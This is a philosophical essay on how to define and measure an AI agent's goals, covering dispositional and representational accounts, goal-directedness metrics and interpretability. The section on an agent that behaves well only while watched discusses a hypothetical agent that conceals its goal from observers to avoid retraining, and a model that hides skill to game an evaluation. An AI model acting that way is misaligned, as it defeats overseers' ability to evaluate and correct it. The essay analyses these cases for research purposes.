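Stalnaker defines belief in terms of desire and desire in terms of belief. He could not avoid this, because the same desire leads to different behaviour in agents with different beliefs. Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach had used this fact against earlier behaviourists, who hoped to define each desire by its own list of behaviours. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block gives the example of someone who wants an ice cream cone. They will take the one you hold out, but not if they mistake it for a tube of axle grease, and not if they would rather avoid owing you a favour. A dispositionalist therefore has to attribute beliefs and desires together, and ask whether the agent's dispositions as a whole are those of something that acts on these beliefs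 to satisfy these desires.

More than one combination of beliefs and desires may fit Stalnaker's definition of desire. When the maze agent runs to an empty corner, the definition allows us to say either that it wants the corner or that it wants the cheese and believes the cheese is there. To choose between these, a dispositionalist needs a further rule about beliefs. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest one when they say that, on Stalnaker's theory, a simple reinforcement learning agent could have beliefs if it responded to changes in its environment in ways that helped it achieve its goals. An agent that runs to the corner wherever the cheese appears doesn't respond to the cheese at all, so there is little reason to credit it with a belief about the cheese.

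### Three versions of the account

In Ruth Barcan Marcus's 1990 version, which is the plainest, someone believes that something is the case if, given their desires, needs and circumstances, they are disposed to act as if it were. Nobody has to interpret them for this to be true. The same view of goals would make the maze agent's goal depend only on where it would run. Schwitzgebel, in *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, counts dispositions to feel and think as well as to act. He also allows for in-between cases, such as a driver who has read that a bridge is closed and heads for it anyway. On his view, the driver partly believes that the bridge is closed, and there is no further fact about whether they believe it. One could similarly say that an agent that runs to the cheese in some mazes and to the corner in others partly has each goal.

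In Daniel Dennett's version, a system has beliefs and desires if an observer can reliably predict its behaviour by taking the *intentional stance*. jbkjr describes the three strategies for predicting a system that Dennett compared in his essay "True Believers". From the *physical stance*, the observer works out what the system will do from its physical make-up and the laws of physics. From the *design stance*, the observer assumes that it will do what its makers designed it to do. From the intentional stance, the observer treats it as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and desire given its situation and purpose, and predicts that it will act accordingly.

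Dennett thought that these beliefs and desires are real patterns in behaviour, which observers find rather than make up. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) held that a pattern in some data is real if there is a description of the data that is shorter than a full list, whether or not anyone has found that description. His example is the Game of Life, a simulation in which the cells of a grid switch on and off according to a simple rule. A five-cell shape called a glider moves diagonally across the grid, and someone who has noticed it can predict where it will be without working out the state of every cell. Dennett accepted that beliefs can be indeterminate even in people, because two interpreters might find different patterns in the same person, each with its own errors, and no deeper fact would show which of them had found the person's real beliefs.

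Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, uses a looser notion in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things in the behaviorist sense* (2023). In this sense, an AI wants an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many kinds of obstacle. Soares argues that any AI able to finish long and unfamiliar projects will have such wants, because these projects keep meeting obstacles nobody planned for.

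These versions can classify the same system differently. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees on cold nights and with the window open, so in Soares's sense it has at least a weak want. Dennett would also ask whether attributing a want to the thermostat helps us predict its behavior better than describing its switch does.

### Measuring goals by prediction

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turned Dennett's question into a calculation. It describes a system either as a *device*, which maps its inputs directly to responses, or as an *agent*, which chooses actions that serve some goal. An observer first gives the two descriptions equal probability, then updates with Bayes' rule after watching the system. The two descriptions are about equally simple for the thermostat. The policy network in AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, plays Go well even without AlphaGo's search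 procedure. It is simpler to describe as an agent, because "it wants to win" is very short and a mechanical description would be a huge list of weights.

They tried this on a triangle that moves around a grid containing four coloured balloons. The device descriptions take account only of the square in front of the triangle and its last move, which still allows about 10<sup>14</sup> different fixed rules. The agent descriptions have the triangle heading for one of the balloons, with some mistakes. These are the odds that follow from their results:

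| What the triangle did | Better description | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 200 million to 1 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | About 940 to 1 |
| Took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would have been enough | Agent | About 98,000 to 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device | About 12 to 1 |

The clumsy trip to the blue balloon is better evidence of a goal than the perfect trip to the magenta one, because the blue balloon is so hard to reach. In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon, then turned towards another. An observer who allowed for changes of goal would be almost certain that the triangle was an agent, while one who assumed a fixed goal would call it a device. Orseau and colleagues accept this and call the probability of agency subjective, because it depends on what the observer already knows and assumes.

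In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) instead measure how strongly an agent is directed at a goal, expressed as a utility function $U$, by how much better than chance the hypothesis "it is optimising $U$" predicts its choices. In their example, a mouse in the middle of a row of squares sees whether the cheese is to the left or the right, then goes one way. Its utility is 1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't.

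The hypothesis has to allow for mistakes, so it gives each action $a$ a probability:

$$\pi_\beta(a) = \frac{e^{\beta U(a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta U(a')}}$$

Here $\beta$ stands for how reliably the mouse goes for higher utility. At zero it chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows it approaches perfection. Of all the policies that get the cheese equally often, this one is the most random, so the hypothesis assumes nothing about the mouse except its success rate. The score uses whichever $\beta$ predicts the mouse best, and compares that prediction with a random guess among the $n$ options, averaged over the choices the mouse actually makes:

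$$\mathrm{MEG}_U = \mathbb{E}\left[\ln \pi_\beta(a) - \ln \tfrac{1}{n}\right]$$

If the mouse goes towards the cheese 90 percent of the time, the best $\beta$ is about 1.1, which predicts exactly that percentage. The score is then

$$0.9 \ln\frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.53 - 0.16 = 0.37$$

in *nats*, the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms. A perfect mouse scores $\ln 2$, or 0.69, one that is right 80 percent of the time scores 0.19, and one that chooses at random scores zero.

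A mouse that runs *away* from the cheese 90 percent of the time also scores 0.37, because a negative $\beta$ predicts its behavior just as well. Armstrong and Mindermann found this ambiguity between wanting the cheese and hating it. MacDermott and colleagues leave it in for simplicity, but point out that making the score negative for any agent that does worse than chance would remove it.

They do exclude the agent whose only goal is to do whatever it does. Any agent that never acts at random gets the highest possible score for that goal, so they measure goal-directedness only towards chosen variables in the world, such as whether the mouse has the cheese, and not towards the agent's own actions. The dispositional account needed this restriction to outcomes. The drawback is that someone has to choose the variables, and an observer who didn't include the cheese would miss the mouse's goal.

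The best-scoring goal can also be narrower than the one that produced the behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues took agents that acted optimally in a small grid and enlarged the rewarded area from one square to several. As the task became easier, the agents' scores for the true reward fell, since many policies would now do well. But when a program searched for the best-fitting utility function, the score stayed high. The agents always went to the nearest rewarded squares, so they looked as if they wanted only those squares.

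### Skill and willingness

An agent may fail to reach a goal because it lacks the skill, and not because it has some other goal. Arghal and colleagues list this among the main problems with behavioural measures. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two by measuring how far a model uses the abilities it is known to have:

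$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{\text{actual performance} - \text{random performance}}{\text{performance with full use of its abilities} - \text{random performance}}$$

Suppose a model has to build a tower from the two tallest blocks on a table. Random choices would give a tower of 15 cm on average, and full use of the model's abilities would give 18 cm. If the model builds a 17 cm tower, it scores two thirds, because it gained 2 of the possible 3 cm over random choice. A model with poor abilities can still score 1 by making full use of them.

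In the experiments, the blocks were between 5 and 10 cm tall. A model could measure them as often as it liked, but each reading was off by around 10 percent. Everitt and colleagues first asked the model to estimate the height of one block and recorded its errors. They then simulated how tall a tower it would build if it measured every block as well as it had measured that one, and compared this with the towers it did build. Other tasks involved dividing the blocks into two towers of similar height, sometimes with random changes to the model's actions and irrelevant passages from Wikipedia.

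The tests, run in March and April 2025, covered eight models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, all since replaced by newer ones. Most did not make full use of their abilities. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then carried on without them. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building towers to order, but no better than the other models when they also had to plan the towers, so their scores for that task were lower. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full use. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped somewhat, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made it do worse.

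The order of the models stayed roughly the same across tasks, which is some evidence that the score captures a stable disposition to pursue the goal in the prompt. But Everitt and colleagues note that developers may also have trained the models to keep their answers short or finish quickly, and a model with that goal would have a reason to stop measuring. A low score could therefore mean that the model has little drive towards any goal, or that another goal competes with the one in the prompt. Chisholm and Geach's point applies here too, since what a model does about one goal depends on what else it wants.

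### Mazes without cheese

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, test MacDermott and colleagues' definition with three changes to the mouse example. First, they remove the cheese. All routes are now equally good for getting cheese, so a mouse that wanders at random behaves just as a cheese-seeker would. Next, they replace the mouse with a stone. The stone can't move, so it does as well as it can. Finally, they replace the cheese with a black hole, which the mouse will end up in whichever way it goes.

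MacDermott and colleagues had proved that an agent always scores zero for a goal it cannot affect, which covers the first two cases. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that this may deal with the stone, but they reply that zero is also the highest score any mouse could get in the maze without cheese, so every mouse is equally goal-directed there. This is true, but it is a weak objection if the score measures evidence, as MacDermott and colleagues say it does, because nobody can learn whether a mouse likes cheese from a maze that has none.

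Rajcic and Søgaard think the result for the black hole depends on what counts as affecting the outcome. The formula gives a score of zero in either case, since both directions have the same utility and every value of $\beta$ predicts a fifty-fifty choice. The mouse could score higher only if the observer counted its route as part of the outcome. Everitt and colleagues' measure gives no score for the black hole or the stone, because full ability and random choice lead to the same result and its formula becomes zero divided by zero.

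A simpler answer follows from the dispositional account itself. A mouse in an empty maze may still be disposed to run to cheese if someone puts some there, just as a glass is fragile even when nothing is hitting it. The stone has no such disposition. So these cases are problems for measures that use a single situation, but not for the claim that a goal is a whole behavioural profile.

Rajcic and Søgaard's other, harder question is how to specify exactly what an agent's goal is. The mouse may want this particular piece of cheese, any cheese, or even cream cheese. It may want to eat the cheese now, or it may settle for claiming it and eating it later. One can always add another condition to the description of a goal, and they see no general way to tell which version an agent has. They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that a score shows only how well someone's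 model fits the agent.

A dispositionalist can answer many of these questions by experiment, for example by swapping one piece of cheese for another and seeing whether the mouse still goes for it. If two descriptions of a goal imply the same behaviour in every possible situation, as with the equivalent rewards in the corridor, the dispositionalist will say that they describe one goal. If the mouse would go for cream cheese on some days and not on others, for no consistent reason, then it is indeterminate whether its goal includes cream cheese. This indeterminacy is only about details, and it can still be true that the mouse wants cheese and not water.

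MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent's choices affect a distant outcome only through some intermediate state, the agent is at least as goal-directed towards the intermediate state as towards the distant outcome. This makes it especially hard for behavioural measures to determine which of the two the agent wants. For example, if a mouse can relieve its hunger only by reaching the cheese, its choices are at least as strong evidence for wanting the cheese as for wanting to relieve its hunger. To tell these apart, an observer would have to create a situation in which the mouse could relieve its hunger some other way.

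### A lookup table that finds the cheese

Block's main argument is that two systems could have exactly the same behavioural dispositions even though only one is intelligent. The number of conversations that people could type in an hour is vast but finite. Block imagines a team of programmers who pick out those in which one speaker always replies sensibly, and store them in a machine. Each time someone types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the whole exchange so far and prints the next line. The machine would reply sensibly to anything, but Block says that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", since the programmers did all the thinking.

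One can build the same kind of case for goals. Suppose a table lists every picture of a maze and, next to each, the move a cheese-seeking agent would make. The table has the same behavioural profile as the agent, so on the dispositional account it has the same goal, even though nothing in it compares routes or looks ahead.

Many dispositionalists would accept this. Someone deciding whether to trust the table in a new maze only needs to know where it will go, and "it goes to the cheese" predicts that perfectly. Dennett's test gives the same result, because the short description still captures the pattern. Block compares the machine to a person who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The brilliance of this player's moves belongs to the grandmasters. The comparison is less convincing for a table produced by training, since no programmer chose the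 moves and there is nobody else the goal could belong to.

A different reply, in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, is that the machine is unintelligent because of its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processing. If so, Block has not found two systems that behave alike but differ in intelligence.

Nobody will encounter such a table in practice, because even a black-and-white picture of 20 by 20 squares has 2<sup>400</sup> possible versions, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. A real network that finds the cheese in a wide range of new mazes must be using a more compact method than looking up each picture. But Block's argument only requires his machine to be possible in principle. If it is, intelligence cannot consist only of facts about what a system would do. Whether having a goal could still consist only of such facts depends on whether goals require thinking, which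 his argument does not settle.

### An agent that behaves well only while watched

A glass packed in foam is still fragile, although it would not break if dropped. Philosophers say the foam *masks* the glass's disposition to break. An AI agent's dispositions could be masked in a more worrying way, since some language models can tell when they are being tested.

Suppose the maze agent always has to choose between the cheese on one side and the corner on the other. It goes to the cheese when a light in the picture shows that someone is watching, and to the corner when the light is off. If the light is on in 99 percent of mazes and the observer ignores it, MacDermott and colleagues' formula gives the agent a score of about 0.64 for getting the cheese, close to the maximum of 0.69. They acknowledge that their measure depends on which situations the agent meets, and suggest that interventions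 might help tell true goals from spurious ones.

Everitt and colleagues' measure has a similar weakness. If the model that built the 17 cm tower hid some of its skill when estimating a single block, the testers might conclude that 17 cm was the tallest tower it could build. Its score would then rise from two thirds to 1, and the model would look fully committed to the task.

Neither result refutes the dispositional account, because the agent's profile includes what it does both with the light on and with it off. The agent might want the corner and believe that anyone who saw it go there would retrain it. Or it might simply go to the cheese when it sees a light and to the corner when it doesn't. An experimenter could test this by leaving the light on but giving the agent good evidence that nobody can retrain it. An agent that was hiding its goal should then run to the corner.

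The account has more trouble with an agent that could never be convinced it was unwatched. Hilary Putnam imagined a community of "super-super-spartans", people who feel pain but have no disposition to show it. An agent that wanted to reach the corner but hid this equally well would have the same dispositions as an honest cheese-seeker. A dispositionalist can say that it therefore *is* a cheese-seeker, which is more reasonable than it sounds, since no input would ever make the agent go to the corner. But this is guaranteed only while the weights stay the same, and developers often train a network further.

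The other option is to count what Block calls *capacities* as well as dispositions. A capacity is a fact about what a system would do given certain internal states as well as certain inputs. The secretive agent would run to the corner if it believed it was unwatched, and the honest one would not. Block recognises that some would see this as too great a concession for a behaviourist. Using this test on a network would require finding the relevant internal state, and the two agents' outward behaviour would not help.

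### Predicting and explaining

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Against dispositionalism*, object that dispositions describe behaviour without explaining it. Their paper is about belief, but they expect similar conclusions to hold for desires and other attitudes. A fragile glass does not break until something hits it, and they argue that a disposition to act likewise needs a mental event to set it off, such as the activation of a representation. If dispositionalists reply that the state underlying the disposition causes the behaviour, they have to say what that state is. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think it can't be a particular kind of brain state, since no single kind seems to correspond to a given belief, and that if it is a representation, dispositionalists have conceded the main point.

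They illustrate this with an old card-sorting experiment. People told to pick out the spades and clubs were much faster and made fewer mistakes than people told to pick out the cards that were neither diamonds nor hearts, although these are the same cards. They think someone in the second group sees a spade, recognises it as a spade and then has to work out that it is neither a diamond nor a heart. A dispositionalist can say that the second group was disposed to sort more slowly, but this only restates the result.

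Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum concede that dispositions are useful for prediction and can add to our understanding. For example, knowing that glass is fragile helps us see why nobody builds cars out of it. Schwitzgebel, whose dispositionalism is the main target of their paper, replies that representationalists assume too much detail about how the mind works, based on what he calls "a cartoon sketch". The same worry applies to trained networks, because designers don't decide how a network will store information, and the stored information may look nothing like a list of beliefs and goals.

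For AI safety, a lack of explanation matters mostly when a system enters situations unlike any that people have seen it in. In a comment on jbkjr's essay, Rohin Shah pointed out that arguments for extinction risk from AI rely on predictions about such situations. The intentional stance may have predicted a system's behaviour well so far, but none of the situations the system faced involved human extinction, so this success gives no reason to trust the stance in situations that do. Shah thought the arguments needed some other basis, such as how the system works inside or which solutions its training method favours. jbkjr agreed that such facts are necessary, but replied that they explain why describing the system in terms of goals will keep working and don't replace the intentional stance as an account of what an agent is. Shah accepted this. On that view, what the CoinRun agent would do in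 levels nobody has generated could make it true that it wants to reach the end of the level, even if the best evidence for this came from looking inside the network.

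## Goals as internal representations

Jerry Fodor, the philosopher who did most to develop the representational account, thought that when we explain someone's action by what they want, we are naming one of its causes. He defended this view in *Psychosemantics* (1987). Philosophers call beliefs, desires, hopes and fears *propositional attitudes*, because each is an attitude to a proposition, something that could be true or false. Jones, Mulaire and Stich (1991), in *Staving Off Catastrophe*, a review of the book, quote the three properties that Fodor took to be essential to these attitudes:

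- They have content, so the facts can match them or fail to match them.
- They have causal powers.
- The generalisations that people rely on in everyday explanations are largely true of them. One is that people tend to do what they believe will get them what they want.

Aydede, in *Language of Thought Hypothesis*, gives an exact statement of the theory. A subject $S$ has an attitude $A$ towards a proposition $P$ if and only if there is an internal representation such that

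- $S$ stands in a certain relation $R$ to the representation, and
- the representation means that $P$.

Each attitude has its own relation $R$, which consists in what the system does with the representation. Philosophers often say that beliefs are in a "belief box" and desires in a "desire box". Each box is a role that a representation can play, and need not be a place in the brain.

The boxes separate a goal from a belief with the same content. Suppose the maze agent has a representation that means "I am on the cheese's square". The agent stops running if this representation is in its belief box, because it believes it has arrived, but runs until it reaches the square if the representation is in its desire box. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that this distinction matters a great deal for safety, since an AI system that believes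 a war has broken out is very different from one that has a war as its goal.

Klempner (1997), in *A Defense of Intentional Realism*, notes that if Fodor is right, someone with a good enough brain scanner and enough psychology could point to part of a person's brain and truthfully say that it is that person's belief that snow is white. Klempner rejects Fodor's theory and mostly sides with Dennett, who compared beliefs to centres of gravity. Objects really have centres of gravity, but nobody could find one by cutting an object open.

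Fodor also held that these representations form a language, with parts that recombine as words do. He argued that anyone who can believe that John loves Mary can also believe that Mary loves John, and that this is hard to explain unless the two thoughts share their parts. Aydede lists the claim about language as a separate thesis. The representational account of goals does not depend on it, because a network could have a state that stands for the top-right corner without anything like a grammar.

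### Explicit, implicit and tacit

A network can be related to a piece of information without having a state that stands for it. In "Styles of Mental Representation" (1982), Dennett distinguished three cases:

- A system represents something *explicitly* if it contains a physical structure that stands for it, along with some mechanism that reads the structure. A maze agent might store the coordinates of its target and pass them to a route planner.
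- It represents something *implicitly* if this follows logically from what it represents explicitly. If the agent stores "the target is the top-right corner" and "the maze is 15 squares wide and 15 high", it implicitly represents the target as being in column 15, even if it never works this out.
- It has *tacit* information if its construction makes it act in accordance with the information, without storing it or anything that implies it. A pocket calculator adds correctly although it contains no statement of the rules of addition. In the same way, an agent's weights might just make it prefer up and right at every junction.

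It is hard to say when information counts as explicit. Kirsh (1990), in *When is Information Explicitly Represented?*, argued that our intuitions about this conflict, and proposed that information is explicit if the system can retrieve it in constant time, however much else it has stored. Suppose a network stores a list of all the squares in a maze that do *not* contain the cheese. The list settles where the cheese is, but the network would have to go through the whole list to find out, which takes longer in a bigger maze, so the cheese's location is not explicit on Kirsh's criterion. *Explicitness with psychological ground* combines this idea with a requirement about structure and treats explicitness as a matter of degree. If that is right, a network may represent its goal explicitly only to some extent.

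A simple probe tests something close to Kirsh's criterion, because it reads information from the activations in one step.

### What a goal representation has to do

According to Chalmers, most theories of what internal states represent rely on the information a state carries, how the system uses it, or both. He notes that the philosopher Jacqueline Harding also requires that the state be able to misrepresent. These three criteria, together with the interventions researchers use to test claims about representation, give four conditions that a state must meet to count as the maze agent's goal representation.

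An internal state that represents a goal has to carry information about the outcome. If the agent wants the cheese, some state should vary with the cheese's location. This condition is easier to meet for beliefs than for goals. Researchers train a probe on examples that differ in what the probe is meant to detect, and although the cheese's location differs from maze to maze, the agent wants the cheese in all of them. If the agent wants the corner, even the location of its target never changes. Its goal may then be fixed in the weights, and comparing its activations across mazes would not reveal it. Researchers would have to compare the agent with other networks, such as ones trained with the cheese in a different corner.

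The agent also has to use the state to choose its moves. Many reinforcement learning networks both choose actions and predict future reward. A state that tracks the cheese might contribute only to the prediction, and a probe would find it just as easily as one that affects the agent's moves.

The third condition is that the state can misfire, because a state that is right whatever triggers it does not represent anything in particular. If a yellow patch on a wall triggers the cheese state and the agent runs to the patch, it has made a mistake about where the cheese is. If the agent merely fails to reach the cheese, its goal is unsatisfied but it has made no error.

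Finally, changing the state has to redirect the agent's behaviour. If an engineer edits it to indicate the bottom-left corner, the agent should take a sensible route there, around the walls. Wandering isn't enough, since damage to almost any important part of the network could cause that.

Even a successful edit may not show whether the edited state was a belief or a goal. Chalmers describes an experiment on a network that had learned the board game Othello from lists of moves. Researchers changed the activity representing a black tile on one square so that it represented a white one, and the network then chose moves that suited the altered board. They had changed something like a belief. Similarly, a cheese-seeking agent would run to the bottom-left corner if an engineer made it "believe" that the cheese was there. The engineer could test whether the edit had instead changed the agent's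 goal by watching what it did when it found the corner empty. An agent that still wanted cheese should look elsewhere, provided it could correct its mistake, while one that now wanted the corner should stay.

A system could meet such conditions for many facts about the world and still have no goals. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that large language models have internal representations by the standards of all the main theories. They leave open whether the models have desires, because it is unclear whether the models' outputs are stable enough to be best explained as promoting a goal. Researchers have also run probes and interventions on maze agents, and the next section covers the results.

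### Inner optimisers and the goal slot

The best-known version of the account in AI safety is from *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. They define an *optimiser* as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score highly on an objective that the system explicitly represents. Training is itself a search of this kind, since it looks for weights that earn a high reward. Hubinger and colleagues worried that training might produce a network that is also an optimiser but has a different objective.

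Suppose the maze network tries out sequences of moves internally, scores each by how close to the corner it ends, and then makes the first move of the best sequence. Its inner objective is to be near the corner, although its programmers rewarded it for reaching the cheese. Another network might make the same moves by turning up or right at every junction, without comparing routes. That network would have no inner objective, but an observer could describe its behaviour as aiming for the corner. Hubinger and colleagues make the same point with a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle but does not search for ways to do so.

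This definition is narrower than Fodor's account. A network that used a state representing the corner to retrieve a memorised route could have a goal representation without being an optimiser.

Two standard learning programs that Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, describes make the difference concrete. R-Max keeps one table of what each action leads to and another of the reward in each state. To choose an action, it works through the possible sequences a fixed number of steps ahead and picks the start of the most rewarding one. It therefore fits the definition of an optimiser. Q-learning keeps only an estimate, $Q(s,a)$, of how much reward will eventually follow from taking action $a$ in state $s$. After each move it adjusts this estimate in the direction of the error

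$$r + \gamma\,Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)$$

where $r$ is the reward it has just received, $s'$ is the state it has reached and $a'$ is the best action there. In the corridor with squares A, B and C, where entering C earns 1 point and $\gamma$ is 0.9, the estimate for moving from B to C rises towards 1. The estimate for moving from A to B then rises towards 0.9, although that move never earns anything itself. The finished table is enough to get the agent to C, but it only lists how good each move is. Nothing in it says that C is what makes the moves good.

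R-Max's reward table is an example of what AI safety researchers call a *goal slot*, a part of a system that describes what to pursue and is separate from the knowledge and skills used to pursue it. If someone moved the reward in the table from C to A, the program would use the same map of the corridor to head for A, whereas Q-learning has no single entry that could be changed to redirect the program.

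Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe an even more literal goal slot in agents that other researchers built around a language model and placed in a simulated town. The program stores each agent's goals in English in a text file and gives them to the language model to plan the agent's day. One agent's goal was to plan a Valentine's Day party, and it invited everyone in town and asked them what activities they would like. If the file had contained a different goal, the agent would have made different plans.

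People designed both of these slots. An explicit goal that a network acquired in training could be much harder to replace, because the weights that encode it might also help the network recognise walls. Some researchers think training is unlikely to produce goal slots at all, for reasons covered in the discussion of agents that pursue an end without representing it.

### Chalmers's programme

Chalmers wants researchers to build *thought logging* systems, which would take in facts about an AI system's workings, and if necessary its environment, and list its propositional attitudes over time. In his example, a chess program's log contains the goal of winning the game, the judgement, with a probability of 0.8, that moving the queen to f8 will win, and the resulting goal of making that move. The log could not be complete, because anything that believes *p* arguably also believes "*p* or *q*"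 for every *q*. It would have to be limited to the attitudes that are active at the time or matter most.

He calls the programme *propositional interpretability*, to distinguish it from looking for concepts. If we find that the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active in a system, we still do not know whether it is representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even once we find the whole proposition, we need to work out whether it is a goal, a belief or a supposition.

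Chalmers's review of the existing methods shows that they are weakest on goals:

- *Causal tracing* locates the activations responsible for an answer by disrupting a network and then restoring its activations piece by piece. Researchers have used it on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. Chalmers suggests that it might also work on sentences that begin "My goal is that", but nobody had yet extended it in this way.
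- *Probes* work for belief-like states. To train one to recognise goals, researchers would need examples of systems whose goals they already knew.
- *Sparse autoencoders* are additional networks that break activations down into features, only a few of which are active at once. One such feature in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet is active when the model is being sycophantic. This could mean that the model has the goal of being sycophantic, but a system can flatter people without having any concept of flattery.
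- *Chains of thought*, the reasoning that some models write out before they answer, can state goals in plain language. However, they leave a lot out, and experiments have found that they often misstate the reasons for an answer.

Chalmers expects thought logging to take decades, and says that a sophisticated AI system could find many ways to evade it. He defines goals broadly enough that even a thermostat has one, to avoid arguments about whether AI systems have minds.

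Chalmers's programme also does not require Fodor's theory to be true. He says a system can have propositional attitudes even if its design has no components corresponding to beliefs and desires. A log could therefore correctly list "reach the corner" as a goal of the maze agent even if no distinguishable state in the network stood for the corner. An inspector could learn the agent's goal from the log, but an engineer would have no particular state to edit.

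### Why look inside

An explicit goal would explain why an agent's behaviour generalises. Suppose the maze agent reaches the cheese in a thousand new mazes. If it stores the cheese's location and plans a route there, that one fact accounts for all of these successes, and we can expect the agent to find its way around a wall that nobody has tried before. If it used a lookup table instead, each correct move would be a separate fact, and we would have no such reason to trust the entries we had not checked. We could use the same explanation to predict where the agent will fail, for example on longer routes if its planner can look only 20 steps ahead.

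The representational account can also assign different goals to agents that behave identically. If one agent wanted the cheese and another wanted to reach the corner but acted like a cheese-seeker on every possible input, their goals would still differ, because different internal states would cause their moves.

Klempner takes a related argument about single actions from Davidson. Someone may have several reasons for doing something but act on only one of them, and Davidson saw no way to identify that reason except as the one that caused the action. In its training mazes, the maze agent would have had a reason for every move whether it wanted the cheese or the corner. A dispositionalist can distinguish these goals only by what the agent would do in other mazes. A representationalist can say that the corner was the agent's goal on a particular run if a state representing the corner caused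 its moves and no state representing the cheese played any part.

Dennett and Klempner would reply that all this could be true of some agents without being what it is to have a goal. The argument from generalisation is open to this reply because it shows only that explicit goals, where they exist, would explain flexible behaviour well. The argument from agents that act alike is stronger, but it assumes that we can say what their internal states represent.

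### The frog and the fly

A frog snaps at flies, but also at small pellets thrown past it, because a state in its visual system responds to any small, dark, moving thing. This state could mean "fly", in which case the frog is wrong about the pellets, or "small dark thing", in which case it is right about them, even though they do it no good. Knowing exactly how the frog's brain works doesn't settle which of these the state means. Fodor used this example in *A Theory of Content* (1990) to argue against explaining what states mean by their biological origins. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* lists more than a dozen attempts to solve the problem and finds no consensus.

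After training with a yellow gem, Koch and colleagues' agent nearly always preferred a yellow star to a red gem. Suppose researchers found a state in the network that responded to both yellow objects and steered the agent towards them. That state could represent the gem, and so be mistaken when it responds to the star, or it could represent yellow things and be correct in both cases. Probes and interventions would give the same results either way.

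According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, Fodor's own answer was a theory called *asymmetric dependence*, which he first published in *Psychosemantics*. On this theory, a state means "dog" if other things trigger it only because dogs do, and dogs would still trigger it if those other things did not. For the gem agent, the theory favours the meaning "yellow thing", because the gem triggers the state only by being yellow. But yellow things trigger the state only because they produce certain values in the picture's pixels. By the same reasoning, the state would mean "pixels with these values", and the agent would almost never be wrong.

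Quine's alternatives also arise here. In a comment on the blog post *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, Frances Egan pointed out that whatever natural relation connects our thoughts to cows also connects them to undetached cow parts and brief stages of cows. Likewise, any state connected to the cheese is also connected to its parts.

This kind of indeterminacy is often harmless. If the gem agent will touch the star and then stop, people can predict that without agreeing on whether it is a mistake. The indeterminacy would matter if the agent could inspect the star. An agent that wanted the gem might then leave the star and keep looking, while one that wanted yellow things would not. More complex agents can correct themselves in this way, which gives us better grounds for saying what their states mean. But a representationalist who uses these grounds is relying on the agent's dispositions to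 settle the content of its goal.

Grant and Phillips-Brown (2019), in *Getting what you want*, give another reason for doing so. In their example, Millie wants to drink milk but is not disposed to drink the spoiled milk in her refrigerator. They conclude that "she wants to drink milk" is true even though only some ways of drinking milk would satisfy her desire. Similarly, a researcher may be right to label an agent's state "reach the cheese" and still not know whether the agent would accept mouldy cheese or break down a wall to get there.

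### Can training history settle it?

Many philosophers have tried to settle what a state means by looking at where it came from. On *teleological* theories, a state's meaning depends on the functions of the systems that produce or use it, and a thing's function is usually what it was selected for (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*). Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander start from the same evolutionary history but disagree about what the state that makes a frog snap at prey means. Millikan looks at the system that uses the state. Snapping has helped frogs survive only when there was food in front of them, so she concludes that the state means something like "food". Neander looks at the part of the visual system that produces the state. Its job is to respond to small, dark, moving things, so on her theory the state means something like "small, dark, moving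 thing".

Fodor objected that evolution could not favour either answer, because where all the small dark things are flies, a frog that snaps at flies eats exactly as much as one that snaps at small dark things. A common reply uses the distinction between "selection of" and "selection for" drawn by Elliott Sober, a philosopher of biology. If a toy sorts balls by letting the small ones fall through holes, and all the small balls happen to be green, the toy selects green balls. But it selects them *for* being small, because their size makes them fall. *On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction* argues that philosophers on both sides of one dispute about content have misused this distinction.

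The view that selection determines an agent's goal is easier to apply to a trained network than to a frog, because we can read the program that gave out the rewards. The maze program checked only whether the agent had touched the cheese, so training selected the agent for reaching the cheese, even though it always reached the corner too. On this view, an agent that runs past the cheese to an empty corner still has the cheese as its goal and is merely malfunctioning. That is a strange description of an agent that navigates perfectly to the corner every time. It would also mean that goal misgeneralisation could not happen in such a case. A supporter of Neander's approach could avoid this by asking what the state responds to in the picture. The case for the corner would then rest on the network's inner workings, since the training history alone does not support it.

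For the gem agent, even the complete history leaves the question open, since the rewards never favoured colour over shape.

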